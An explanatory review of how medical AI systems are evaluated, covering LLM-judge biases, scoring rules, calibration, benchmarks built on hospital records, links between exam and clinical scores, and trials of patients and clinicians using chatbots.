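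That is a modest standard. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, most of which had only two or three graders. Two people who each answered "met" at random 77% of the time would disagree on about 35%. Physicians therefore agreed more often than chance would predict, but the two disagreement rates imply a kappa of less than 0.4.

Very little of the disagreement came from some physicians being stricter than others. Borgohain and Mariathas found that missing context or ambiguous wording in a conversation more than doubled the odds that physicians would disagree, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer test conversations might reduce disagreement a little, but missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in it.

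### Leniency, favouritism and length

An LLM judge can agree with doctors on most answers and still err mostly in one direction. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and checked whether models responded with suitable caution. Four LLM judges each credited between 66% and 84% of 50 responses with suitable caution, while two independent clinicians credited 52% and 70%.

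All four automated judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but the other clinician's rate falls within the judges' range. Afrasyab checked the 33 shortened prompts and found that 14 were still answerable, so a confident answer to those may have been reasonable. A judge's strictness also depends on its instructions. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) mentions an automated examiner for medical students that marked leniently until it was explicitly told to be stricter.

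Models used as judges also tend to favour their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model had written each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models placed it, and all eight models favoured themselves.

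We can tell this is a bias even without doctors' rankings. If every model ranked the answers to a question correctly, their own answers would take each place from first to eighth once and average 4.5. A difference of 1.22 means the models ranked their own answers at about 3.4 on average.

Philipp and colleagues also found that four of five judges marked their own answers correct more often than unrelated judges did, by 8 to 16 percentage points. This result is harder to interpret because a judge that is lenient towards all answers would show the same pattern. Rankings avoid this problem because a judge can't rank every answer first.

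Yes-or-no criteria don't remove the bias either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested twelve models as judges on HealthBench, using the majority vote of five large models as the reference. Self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points, and GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about four. But only six of the twelve judges overrated their own answers more than those of unrelated models, and Llama 4 Maverick scored its own less generously. The bias was stronger on criteria with negative points, such as the one that made the difference between 28% and 72% in the chest-pain example.

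Long answers may have an advantage too. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long clinical answers kept high scores even when researchers paired them with unrelated questions. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which isn't specifically about medicine, found that most of the judges it tested preferred longer answers, but Claude Sonnet 4 preferred shorter ones. According to the website LLM Reference, scores on HealthBench Professional, a newer version of OpenAI's benchmark, are adjusted for length.

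### Credit for long lists

Even when doctors grade the answers, the scoring rule can favour those that list more possibilities. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) tested o1-preview on 143 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Two physicians rated each list of possible diagnoses from 0 to 5 using the Bond score, which gives a 5 if the exact diagnosis is anywhere on the list. The model's list included the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and put it first in 52%.

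The study appeared in *Science* in April 2026. *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, by a critic writing as allenlimd, cites its results on 101 cases that overlap with an earlier study of physicians. On those cases, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis first 66.3% of the time and in its top ten 81.2% of the time. The critic attributes the 15-point difference to listing many diagnoses rather than to precision, and notes that the prompt did not limit how many the model could give.

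Doctors want several possible diagnoses at an early stage, so it makes sense to give some credit for a list. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Ewen Harrison, a professor of surgery and data science, saw potential in such systems as second-opinion tools when it is important to consider a wider range of diagnoses, but he also said that a good list is not the same as better care. The Bond score is flawed because it gives a precise list no advantage over a long one. The all-or-nothing rule in the MSD vignettes has the opposite flaw, since it fails an answer for one extra condition.

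The objection is stronger for the study's five cases about what to do next for a patient. In the preprint, o1-preview's median score on these cases was 86% (89% in the published version), compared with 42% for GPT-4 and 34% for physicians using conventional resources. According to the critic, one question about unexplained weight loss offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts nothing for unnecessary or wrong tests. A CT scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns the same credit as screening for food insecurity.

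Under such a rule, it always pays to add another item. Suppose an item has a probability p of earning one point, and a wrong item costs d points. Adding it raises the expected score only if

p > d / (1 + d)

If wrong items carry no deduction, including an item raises the expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. A half-point deduction means that chance must be better than one in three.

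Brodeur and colleagues can reasonably defend their scoring because experts had developed the rubrics for an earlier study, and o1-preview received the same cases and prompt as GPT-4. The rule also rewarded GPT-4 for listing items, yet GPT-4 scored less than half as much as o1-preview, so the rule alone doesn't guarantee a high score. It could still explain part of the lead if o1-preview's answers were longer. The physicians' answers were scored in the earlier study by different graders. Regrading all the answers with a deduction for inappropriate items would show how much of o1-preview's lead remains.

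The critic considers the test on emergency patients the study's strongest evidence and describes the results as the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis was listed first. The preprint instead counted cases with a Bond score of 4 or 5, which can be given for a diagnosis anywhere on the list. The physicians in that test also gave lists, so the same rule applied to them.

### Calibration

Accuracy also leaves out calibration, the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. GPT-5.5's average confidence on MetaMedQA, for example, was about six points higher than its accuracy. For systems that predict a patient's risk, AUC doesn't measure calibration either. If a system doubled everyone's estimated risk, its AUC would stay the same because the order of patients would not change. But patients with a true risk of 10% would be given an estimate of 20%, and some might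 get treatment they don't need.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures this mismatch. Researchers group patients with similar predicted risks and compare the average prediction in each group with the share who had the outcome. They then average the differences, usually giving larger groups more weight. If every patient has a true risk of 10% and a predicted risk of 20%, the ECE is 0.10.

*Auto-MD-bench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents that build medical prediction models on their own. The agents worked on 15 tasks, and the instructions for each named a main performance measure, such as AUC. The study compared their results with those of simple baseline models that used fixed settings.

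| System | Average score on the main measure | Average ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple baselines | 0.487 | 0.027 |
| Autoresearch | 0.518 | 0.075 |
| Codex | 0.517 | 0.086 |
| AIDE | 0.474 | 0.128 |
| AI Scientist v2 | 0.355 | 0.072 |

Autoresearch and Codex beat the baselines on the main measure, but their calibration errors were about three times as large. In 14% of the valid runs, the agents submitted averaged ranks as if they were probabilities, and these runs accounted for 75% of the excess error. A rank shows that one patient is at higher risk than another, but not how high either risk is.

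The agents' predictions were much better calibrated when the instructions mentioned calibration. On a diabetes task, adding expected calibration error (ECE) to the stated goal cut the average ECE from 0.172 to 0.016, while the AUC stayed about the same (0.676 and 0.683). Results varied widely between runs with the original goal, so the exact size of the improvement is uncertain. All four agents used the same language model, Qwen3.8 Flash, and other models might choose better methods without the reminder.

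### Severity of errors

Most text metrics also treat a dangerous mistake much like a harmless one. Under CheXbert, missing a collapsed lung and inventing a minor bone change each count as one error. CRIMSON, the metric that Baharoon and colleagues developed, gives each abnormal finding a weight: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it would change the patient's care but isn't urgent, 0.25 if it has little effect and 0 if it is expected or benign. In its simplest form, when the report gets no details of its findings wrong,

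score = (weight of correct findings − weight of false findings) / weight of all findings in the reference

Suppose the reference lists a life-threatening tension pneumothorax, with a weight of 1, and a lung nodule, with a weight of 0.5. A report that misses only the nodule scores 0.67, and one that misses only the pneumothorax scores 0.33. A finding's weight can also depend on the patient's age. Calcium in the aorta has no weight at 75 but may have some at 25, when it is unusual.

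When Baharoon and colleagues weighted CRIMSON's error counts by severity, the correlation with radiologists' error counts rose from 0.72–0.74 to 0.77–0.80. The gain was modest, but the radiologists counted every significant error equally, so this comparison can't show the full benefit of weighting. GPT-5.2 identifies the findings and assigns the weights, so CRIMSON still depends on a language model's judgement.

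### When automated scoring is adequate

Automated scoring works best for comparing whole systems on short answers with a known key. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) found that models' average scores on short medical answers had a correlation with human grades of 0.98 for an LLM judge and 0.80 for BERTScore. Mistakes on individual answers can cancel out in these averages, so a judge can rank models well and still misjudge many answers. Nananukul and Kejriwal used a judge for a similar task when they withheld the answer options.

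Longer texts are harder to score. *Beyond the Individual* (2026) compared physicians' ratings with an LLM judge's on notes that models had written from patients' initial information. On one dataset, the two sets of ratings correlated at between 0.66 and 0.86, depending on the rating scheme. That is probably enough for a developer to tell whether a new version is much better than the last, but it isn't enough to separate two models three points apart, especially if one comes from the same company as the judge.

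*AI Consilium* recommends comparing an automated judge with physicians separately on each criterion, because a judge that agrees with them on correctness may not agree with them on completeness or safety. Kontogeorgis and colleagues suggest using automatic metrics to develop and rank models and to monitor large numbers of reports, while radiologists check a smaller sample against the images. They found no metric that could replace a radiologist's judgement of whether a report is acceptable.

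## Models tested on real patient records and clinical tasks

Few evaluations use data from real patient care, but those that do have become much larger. Many draw on MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database that also supplied MultiCogEval's cases.

### Cases in which the model requests the tests

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, used this database to build a test from 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain. Each had one of four diseases: appendicitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder), diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel wall) or pancreatitis (an inflamed pancreas). As in MultiCogEval, the model starts with the history of the patient's illness and requests examinations, tests and scans until it gives a diagnosis. It must also propose a treatment plan, and it has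 no list of diagnoses to choose from.

At the time, the database's rules didn't allow researchers to send records to companies such as OpenAI and Google, so Hager and colleagues tested only Llama 2 and models derived from it, which they could run themselves. They also made an easier version of the test that gives the model all the useful findings at the start.

| Model | All findings given at the start | Model requests findings |
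|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 58.8% | 45.5% |
| OASST | 67.8% | 54.9% |
| WizardLM | 65.1% | 53.9% |

Four hospital doctors were given all the findings for 80 of the patients and made a diagnosis for each. The German residents averaged 87.5% and a more senior American doctor scored 92.5%. The models scored 16 to 25 points below the doctors' average. The doctors did not take the version that required requesting findings, so the last column has no human comparison.

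The models often skipped steps that medical guidelines require. WizardLM requested a physical examination for only 63.9% of patients. Among patients with pancreatitis, OASST ordered a pancreatic enzyme test, a key blood test for the disease, for 56.5% and correctly diagnosed only 44.1%. The models consistently recommended removing an inflamed appendix, but they rarely recommended bowel surgery for patients whose diverticulitis had perforated the colon.

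The models also had trouble reading laboratory results. Hager and colleagues gave them each result with its normal range and asked whether it was low, normal or high, a task that requires comparing numbers but no medical knowledge. OASST did best, but recognised only 70.2% of the low results and 77.2% of the high ones.

Presenting the same findings in a different order changed Llama 2 Chat's accuracy on pancreatitis by up to 18 points. The best order differed between diseases, so a doctor would have had to guess the diagnosis to know which order to use. Extra information could also lower accuracy, as Llama 2 Chat scored 21.6 points higher on pancreatitis when it was given only the history and laboratory results.

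### Newer models on the same hospital's records

Newer models do far better on records from this hospital. Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, including Hager, built a larger test with 10,000 cases and 19 diseases (*MIMIC-Note-Extract*, 2026). The model has to specify each examination or test it requests, such as an examination of the abdomen or a troponin test for heart damage. The larger models diagnosed 82–88% of cases correctly. Qwen3.5 2B, about a thirty-fifth the size of the models Hager and colleagues tested, got 51.3%, which is close to those models' scores, although the cases are different.

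*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent, MIRA, with doctors who also had to gather the information themselves. MIRA questions a simulated patient, orders tests and prescribes treatment in a virtual record system. It correctly diagnosed 87.8% of 311 cases covering eight diseases. Four board-certified physicians got 78.1% of the same cases right, and a second group of six doctors, mostly residents, got 71.1%.

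The physicians used the same system under the same conditions as MIRA, so a wrong diagnosis on record would count against both. But the simulation may not have reflected how the physicians usually work. The board-certified physicians requested a physical examination in 87.8% of cases, compared with 97.1% for MIRA, and it is hard to believe that they would leave one in eight emergency patients unexamined in practice.

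In *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a later version of MIRA with three recent language models on 546 admissions covering 12 diseases. They also tested their own system, Decision2Care, which uses Jev, the model that assigns probabilities to options. The table groups their results by disease.

| System | Hager's four diseases (383 cases) | Eight other diseases (163 cases) | All 546 cases |
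|---|---|---|---|
| MIRA with Claude Sonnet 5 | 95.8% | 82.1% | 91.7% |
| MIRA with GLM-5 | 93.5% | 81.3% | 89.9% |
| Decision2Care with Jev | 89.6% | 79.1% | 86.5% |
| MIRA with GPT-OSS-120B | 91.0% | 74.3% | 86.1% |

Hager's four diseases make up 70% of the cases, so they dominate the overall scores. With Claude Sonnet 5, MIRA got 99.2% of appendicitis cases right, but only 53.3% of pneumonia cases and 40.0% of cases of one type of brain haemorrhage. The last two figures are uncertain because they come from 21 and seven patients, respectively. If every disease counted equally, the overall score would be 82.3% instead of 91.7%.

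Real records can also be easier than published cases. Jev chose the correct diagnosis from four options in 59.8% of the journal cases in DiagnosisArena, compared with its 86.5% on this test. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, while most of the patients in this test had common diseases.

Some of the weaknesses reported in 2024 seem much smaller in Decision2Care. When Bao and colleagues reordered the options, reworded the questions or reformatted the record, its accuracy changed by at most 2.1 points. Removing two pancreatic enzyme results lowered its accuracy on pancreatitis by 54 points, so it clearly used those results. These tests differ from those Hager and colleagues ran, and they cover only one system.

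### The diagnosis on record

All these studies treat the recorded diagnosis as the correct answer, but that diagnosis dates from the end of the hospital stay. An emergency doctor could make a sensible judgement with the information available at the time and still not match the final diagnosis. Ferber and colleagues point out that the record may also leave out some of what the staff knew when the patient arrived. For both reasons, even an excellent doctor might score well below 100%.

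Some errors are also close to the right answer. Decision2Care gave 144 wrong answers for cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) over five runs, and 103 of them were gallstones without inflammation. Meditron, a medical model in the 2024 study, made the same mistake. Cholecystitis needs more urgent treatment than gallstones without inflammation, but the answer "gallstones" still identifies the right organ and the usual cause.

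The official scoring program for ER-Reason, a test based on emergency department notes, can match answers to a table of diagnosis codes. *MedGuideX* (2026) reports that the resulting score covers only a small, unrepresentative subset of the cases. A model's score could therefore depend on which diagnoses are in the table.

Other features of the records make the task easier than real care. A radiologist has already interpreted every scan, so the model reads a description instead of an image. Hager and colleagues removed the radiologists' conclusions, but 82.7% of the reports on patients with appendicitis still described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. In addition, the model can get results only for tests that the hospital's doctors chose to order.

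The selection of cases also makes the test easier for the model. Schwethelm and colleagues chose diseases that a model could diagnose with the available tools, and kept only patients with enough evidence on record. They also note that discharge summaries, which supplied much of their data, may omit distracting observations and diagnoses that doctors considered and rejected. Because these summaries are written after the diagnosis, they can present a clearer case than the one the doctors faced.

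### Eight kinds of task in BRIDGE

Diagnosis is only part of clinical work. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. Most tasks use hospital notes or case reports, and 19 use online consultations between patients and doctors. Each task has its own main metric, and a model's overall score, from 0 to 100, is the average across tasks.

Without worked examples in the prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score, 44.8. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o both scored 44.2. The best score for each kind of task varied much more:

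| Kind of task | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether one statement follows from another | 87.6 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Sorting texts into categories, such as diagnoses | 70.9 | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Finding and labelling medical terms | 49.4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Judging how similar two texts are | 48.5 | HuatuoGPT-o1-72B |
| Summarising | 34.7 | Gemma-2-27B |
| Extracting events and their details | 31.8 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
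| Answering questions in free text | 18.4 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Assigning standard medical codes | 9.9 | DeepSeek-R1 |

*Nature Biomedical Engineering* published the BRIDGE study in June 2026. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reported that the best model scored up to 92 on exams but handled fewer than half of BRIDGE's tasks. This mixes up two models, because the 92 is DeepSeek-R1's exam score and Gemini 2.5 Flash is the model that averaged 44.8 on BRIDGE. It also treats that average, which combines different metrics, as a pass rate. A score of 18 on a free-text task doesn't necessarily mean that 82% of the answers were wrong, because a metric that counts shared words can give a very low score to a correct answer that is worded differently.

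Part of the loss seems to come from unfamiliar formats. When Wu and colleagues added five randomly chosen examples to each prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's score rose from 43.8 to 55.5. A model can't learn much medicine from five examples, but it can learn which labels to use and how much text to mark. Scores for assigning codes stayed low even with examples, at around 15.

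The effect of language is easier to interpret, because one English task also has a Russian translation. Every model did better on the English version. The medical content is the same, so the difference must come from the models' weaker Russian or from flaws in the translation.

Wu and colleagues took the correct answers from the original datasets without having clinicians recheck them, and they did not have clinicians do the tasks. If two experienced coders often chose different codes for the same note, even a very good coder might score far below 100. Without clinicians' scores for comparison, BRIDGE is more useful for choosing between models than for judging whether any of them is good enough.

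MedHELM, the suite of 37 benchmarks, starts instead from a list of clinical tasks that its creators mapped with clinicians. This makes it easier to see which parts of clinical work a score covers. Wu and colleagues object that it mixes a limited amount of hospital data with questions from exams and the research literature. Its overall average therefore has the same problem as other mixed scores.

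### Thirteen cardiology tasks

*CardioBench* (Li, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,263 items, using records from a single hospital in Shanghai. GPT-5.4 had the highest average across the 13 tasks, 62.6 out of 100, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest, 53.2. Scores varied much more between tasks, with a gap of 69 points compared with about nine between models. The average score was 86.4 for combining laboratory and imaging reports into one summary and 17.3 for reading ECGs.

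For 12 of the tasks, the score combines two measures. Cardiologists wrote a list of key points for each item, and one measure is the share of these that the answer includes. The other is a general rating of the answer's clinical quality, which Li and colleagues say is given by a language model. The two measures often differ. On emergency treatment, for example, the models averaged 86.8 for quality but included only 34.8% of the key points.

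The combined score for emergency treatment is 60.8, exactly halfway between the two measures, although Li and colleagues write that key points have more weight. This combined score is not very informative, because an answer can read like a competent plan but fail to warn against a drug that the patient must not have, or to mention the sign that should prompt a call for help. However, the lists of key points may include some that a busy cardiologist would leave unsaid, and the study doesn't report how many of these points cardiologists would mention without seeing the list.

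The low ECG score is more convincing, because the two measures are within two points of each other and no model scored above 20.2. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 comparison in which general models did much worse than a dedicated ECG system. The models had to read an image of the recording, so the result doesn't show how well they would reason from a correct written description of it.

The ethics score is much harder to trust. On 215 questions with five options each, the models averaged 17.3%, slightly below the 20% expected from guessing. A model that guessed on that many questions would usually score between about 15% and 25%, and all seven scored in that range. An accidentally shuffled answer key would produce similar results. Li and colleagues suggest checking the key and the order of the options before drawing conclusions about the models.

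Leaving out this one task would raise the average model's overall score by about 3.4 points, more than the 2.6-point gap between the two best models.

### Scores on knowledge and practice

In *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models*, Gong, Bang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 39 benchmarks and classed 21 as knowledge-based, 15 as practice-based and three as a mixture. Leading models scored 84–90% on exams in the style of the US medical licensing exam, but 45–69% on practice-based benchmarks. Gong and colleagues conclude that exam scores are a misleading measure of readiness for clinical use.

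Gong and colleagues could not pool the results because the benchmarks used different metrics. They reported each score as published, so the difference between the two ranges does not measure a single gap. The practice-based figures include 45.8% on DiagnosisArena, 60% on HealthBench and 69.7% on MedAgentBench, which tests agents in a virtual record system. HealthBench's 60% is a share of available points after deductions, so it can't be compared directly with 90% of exam questions answered correctly.

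Some "practice-based" benchmarks also use data that didn't come from patient care. DiagnosisArena uses journal cases, filtered to remove those that models solved easily, and most of HealthBench's conversations are synthetic. The review may also have missed papers. Its search of MEDLINE, the main index of medical research, returned only four papers, while its search of Embase returned 3,834. This suggests a fault in the MEDLINE search, although the searches of other databases may have found the missing papers.

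Exam scores could still help in choosing a model even if there is a real gap between exam and clinical scores, since a gap of the same size for every model would leave the ranking unchanged. Checking whether exams rank models correctly for clinical tasks requires measuring how well the two sets of scores correlate across models.

### How well exam scores predict clinical results

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) examined how closely models' rankings on benchmarks match their rankings on clinical tasks, using 702 results for 85 models from 168 published studies. They calculated the correlation for each clinical task and benchmark, then averaged the correlations for each benchmark, giving somewhat more weight to larger studies. MedQA had the highest average rank correlation with clinical results, at 0.59. The medical benchmarks correlated more strongly with one another, at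 0.79 on average.

Another measure of rank correlation, Kendall's tau, is easier to interpret. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order is

(1 + tau) / 2

For MedQA, tau was 0.52, so the model with the higher MedQA score also did better on the clinical task in about 76% of pairs. A coin toss would get 50%. The figure depends heavily on the task:

| Kind of clinical task | Number of tasks | Rank correlation with MedQA | Pairs in the same order |
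|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 5 | 0.80 | 87% |
| Clinical knowledge | 25 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Diagnosis | 26 | 0.70 | 81% |
| Answering patients | 7 | 0.52 | 72% |
| Overall management | 14 | 0.48 | 73% |
| Extracting information | 13 | 0.28 | 60% |

MedQA therefore seems a fair guide to which model will do better at diagnosis, but a poor guide to which will do better at extracting information from notes. The figure for treatment comes from only five tasks.

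Kim and Yoon could not find 42.4% of the medical benchmark scores they needed for this analysis, so they estimated them by multiple imputation. This method predicts a model's missing score from its scores on other benchmarks, and repeats the prediction to show how uncertain it is. When they hid 10% of the known scores as a check, the predictions were off by about two points on average, which is accurate enough to tell a weak model from a strong one. But the estimates make the benchmarks look more alike, so small differences between the benchmarks' correlations mean little.

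About 78% of the results that Kim and Yoon call "real-world" came from written cases, quizzes or board exams, and 66% came from multiple-choice questions, so part of the correlation is between one exam and another. MedQA scores had a correlation of 0.76 with board exam results and 0.54 with results on written cases. The multiple-choice format seems to matter less, since the correlation was 0.60 for multiple-choice tests and 0.55 when people rated the answers.

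The link may not be specific to medicine either. Scores on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinical results, the same as scores on MedMCQA. A model that is better at most things will tend to do better on both exams and clinical tasks, even if the exams don't measure any particular clinical skill.

Noise in the studies works in the opposite direction and can make an exam look less predictive than it is. The usual formula for this effect is

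measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

where a reliability of 1 means that a test has no random error. Suppose the exam has a reliability of 0.9 and the clinical test, with fewer cases and less consistent grading, has 0.6. A true correlation of 0.80 would then appear as 0.59. These reliabilities are invented, but some of the clinical studies had as few as 20 cases, and the average task compared only 3.6 models. With three models, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1 if there are no ties.

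The studies date from January 2025 or earlier and include models as different in ability as GPT-4 and small versions of Llama. Predicting which of two models is better is easier when they differ that much. The 76% is unlikely to hold for two current models that score 95% and 96% on MedQA, because a few faulty questions may explain the difference.

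## Studies of patients and clinicians using the systems

To find out whether a model helps people, researchers have to give it to some people and not others, then compare their results. They should assign people to the two groups at random, because people who choose to use a chatbot may differ from those who don't.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran such an experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant received up to two of ten invented scenarios, written as if the participant had the symptoms at home. The conditions ranged from hay fever and the common cold to a blood clot in the lung and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions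 they had considered.

Three doctors drafted the scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed conditions that could explain each case, and their combined lists became the answer key. A response counted as correct if it named at least one condition in the key.

Bean and colleagues randomly assigned the participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot based on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most used a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses. The models also answered the same questions on their own, with the full text of each scenario.

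| Model | Named a relevant condition on its own | Mentioned one when talking to a participant | Chose the right level of care on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The people using these models did much worse. They named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of responses and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%, where guessing would get 20%. The control group did about as well on the level of care but significantly better on the conditions, with odds of naming a relevant one 1.76 times those of the chatbot users. Odds are the share of correct responses divided by the share of incorrect ones, so if a third of the chatbot users' responses were correct, about 47% of the control group's would be.

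Reports of the experiment have both understated and overstated how poorly chatbot users did compared with the control group. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes the chatbot users as no better than the control group, although they were worse at naming conditions. Luc Rocher, one of the researchers, wrote in a post reproduced by Crooks and Liars (2026) that people are better off using online searches or their own judgement. But the control group was no better at choosing the level of care, which is the decision that matters most in an emergency.

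The scoring rule may exaggerate the fall from 95% to 34%. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one correct condition, and wrong conditions carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average, and a model can easily list more. The comparison with the control group doesn't have this problem, because the same rule applied to both groups.

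### Where the information went missing

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the participant's first message left out important details. Seven of those participants added symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. OpenAI had objected that the test of ChatGPT Health allowed no follow-up questions, but these participants could talk for as long as they liked, and several still didn't give the model enough information. One deliberately held back information to test the chatbot's suggestions.

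The models also made mistakes. In two cases, a model gave a correct answer and then added wrong ones when the participant supplied more details. In two others, it responded mainly to a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, a model recommended calling part of a US phone number and also Australia's emergency number. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model's advice was to seek emergency care in one case and to lie down in a dark room in the other.

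More was lost after the model had replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but participants named one in at most 34.5% of their responses. If we assume that participants were right only when the model had mentioned the answer, they adopted it about half the time:

0.345 / 0.69 = 0.50

Participants had difficulty choosing among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

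### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 MedQA questions about the ten scenarios' conditions and compared each model's accuracy on them with its users' results. The exam score was higher in 56 of 60 comparisons. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

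Across scenarios, exam scores and users' scores were largely unrelated. This is partly expected, because the exam scores for individual conditions are rough, with only six questions about tinnitus and ten about subarachnoid haemorrhage. The experiment also can't show whether people do better with a model that has a higher overall MedQA score, since that would require testing many more than three models.

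Simulated users are another common substitute for people. Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient in 300 conversations and instructed it to use simple language and not invent symptoms. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time, which made the chatbots look far more helpful than they were to real people.

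The simulated patients also behaved too uniformly. For 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did. Their results weakly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard when choosing the level of care, and did not predict which they would find hard when naming conditions. This is a reason for caution about benchmarks such as HealthBench, where most conversations are synthetic.

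### Whether newer models would help more

All three models date from 2024. An OpenAI spokesperson quoted by Crooks and Liars said that current versions of ChatGPT answer health questions significantly better than the tested version, which the company has phased out. That is very likely true, but the tested models already had the knowledge to answer correctly. Adam Mahdi, whose laboratory ran the experiment, said in the Science News article *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* that "people struggle to get useful advice" from AI that has the medical knowledge.

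If a more knowledgeable model mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations and users still accepted the suggestion half the time, they would be right in about 48% of cases, roughly the same as the control group. To do clearly better than a search engine, the model would also have to make people more likely to accept a correct suggestion. Newer models might do this by asking more questions and giving a single recommendation, but only an experiment with people can confirm it.

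Syfrah (2025) describes a similar trial, registered in November 2025, in which participants use either a language model or a search engine on 48 written cases. The trial measures whether a participant's top three diagnoses include the correct one and whether the participant chooses the correct urgency level out of four. Limiting participants to three diagnoses removes much of the advantage of listing many.

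Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) describes a study at one hospital in which physicians watched every conversation. They never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. With only 98 conversations, the true rate of such stops could still be as high as about 4%. The study had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it, so it is better evidence that supervised use is feasible than that patients benefit.

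### Doctors working on written cases

Access to a model doesn't reliably improve doctors' work, even though they should be better than the public at describing a case and judging the answer. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effect on clinical reasoning, describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues as the most rigorous test of open-ended diagnosis it found. Fifty physicians worked through complex written cases, and half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources.

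The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for physicians without it. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an adjusted difference of 2 points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians wrote poor prompts, held on to their first impressions or dismissed correct suggestions, but the trial didn't test these explanations.

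*Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another review, describes a second trial, in which 92 physicians worked on five cases about managing a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) but took about two minutes longer per case. A model may help more with management than with diagnosis, because a physician can add a forgotten step to a plan without giving up a first impression. The scoring could also explain part of the difference if it rewarded longer plans.

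The radiology experiment *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that physicians' accuracy also depended heavily on the format of the model's advice. Physicians who received a standard answer were 5.0 points more accurate than physicians without advice, and those who received a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, though both confidence intervals include zero.

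*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which students benefited. This fits the idea that people with less training have more to gain. Two projects in African clinics, where staff with about three years of training see many of the patients, are a harder test of this idea.

### A safety net in Kenyan clinics

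Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers, who are not physicians, see most of the patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the electronic record as the officers work. When an officer finishes an entry, such as the diagnosis, the tool shows a green tick, a yellow advisory that the officer can ignore, or a red alert that the officer must acknowledge before continuing. The officer makes the final decision.

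*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without a tool called AI Consult. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. It prevented a diagnostic error in about one visit in 18 and a treatment error in about one in 14. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they did not feel better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and Nairobi County, so an independent trial is desirable.

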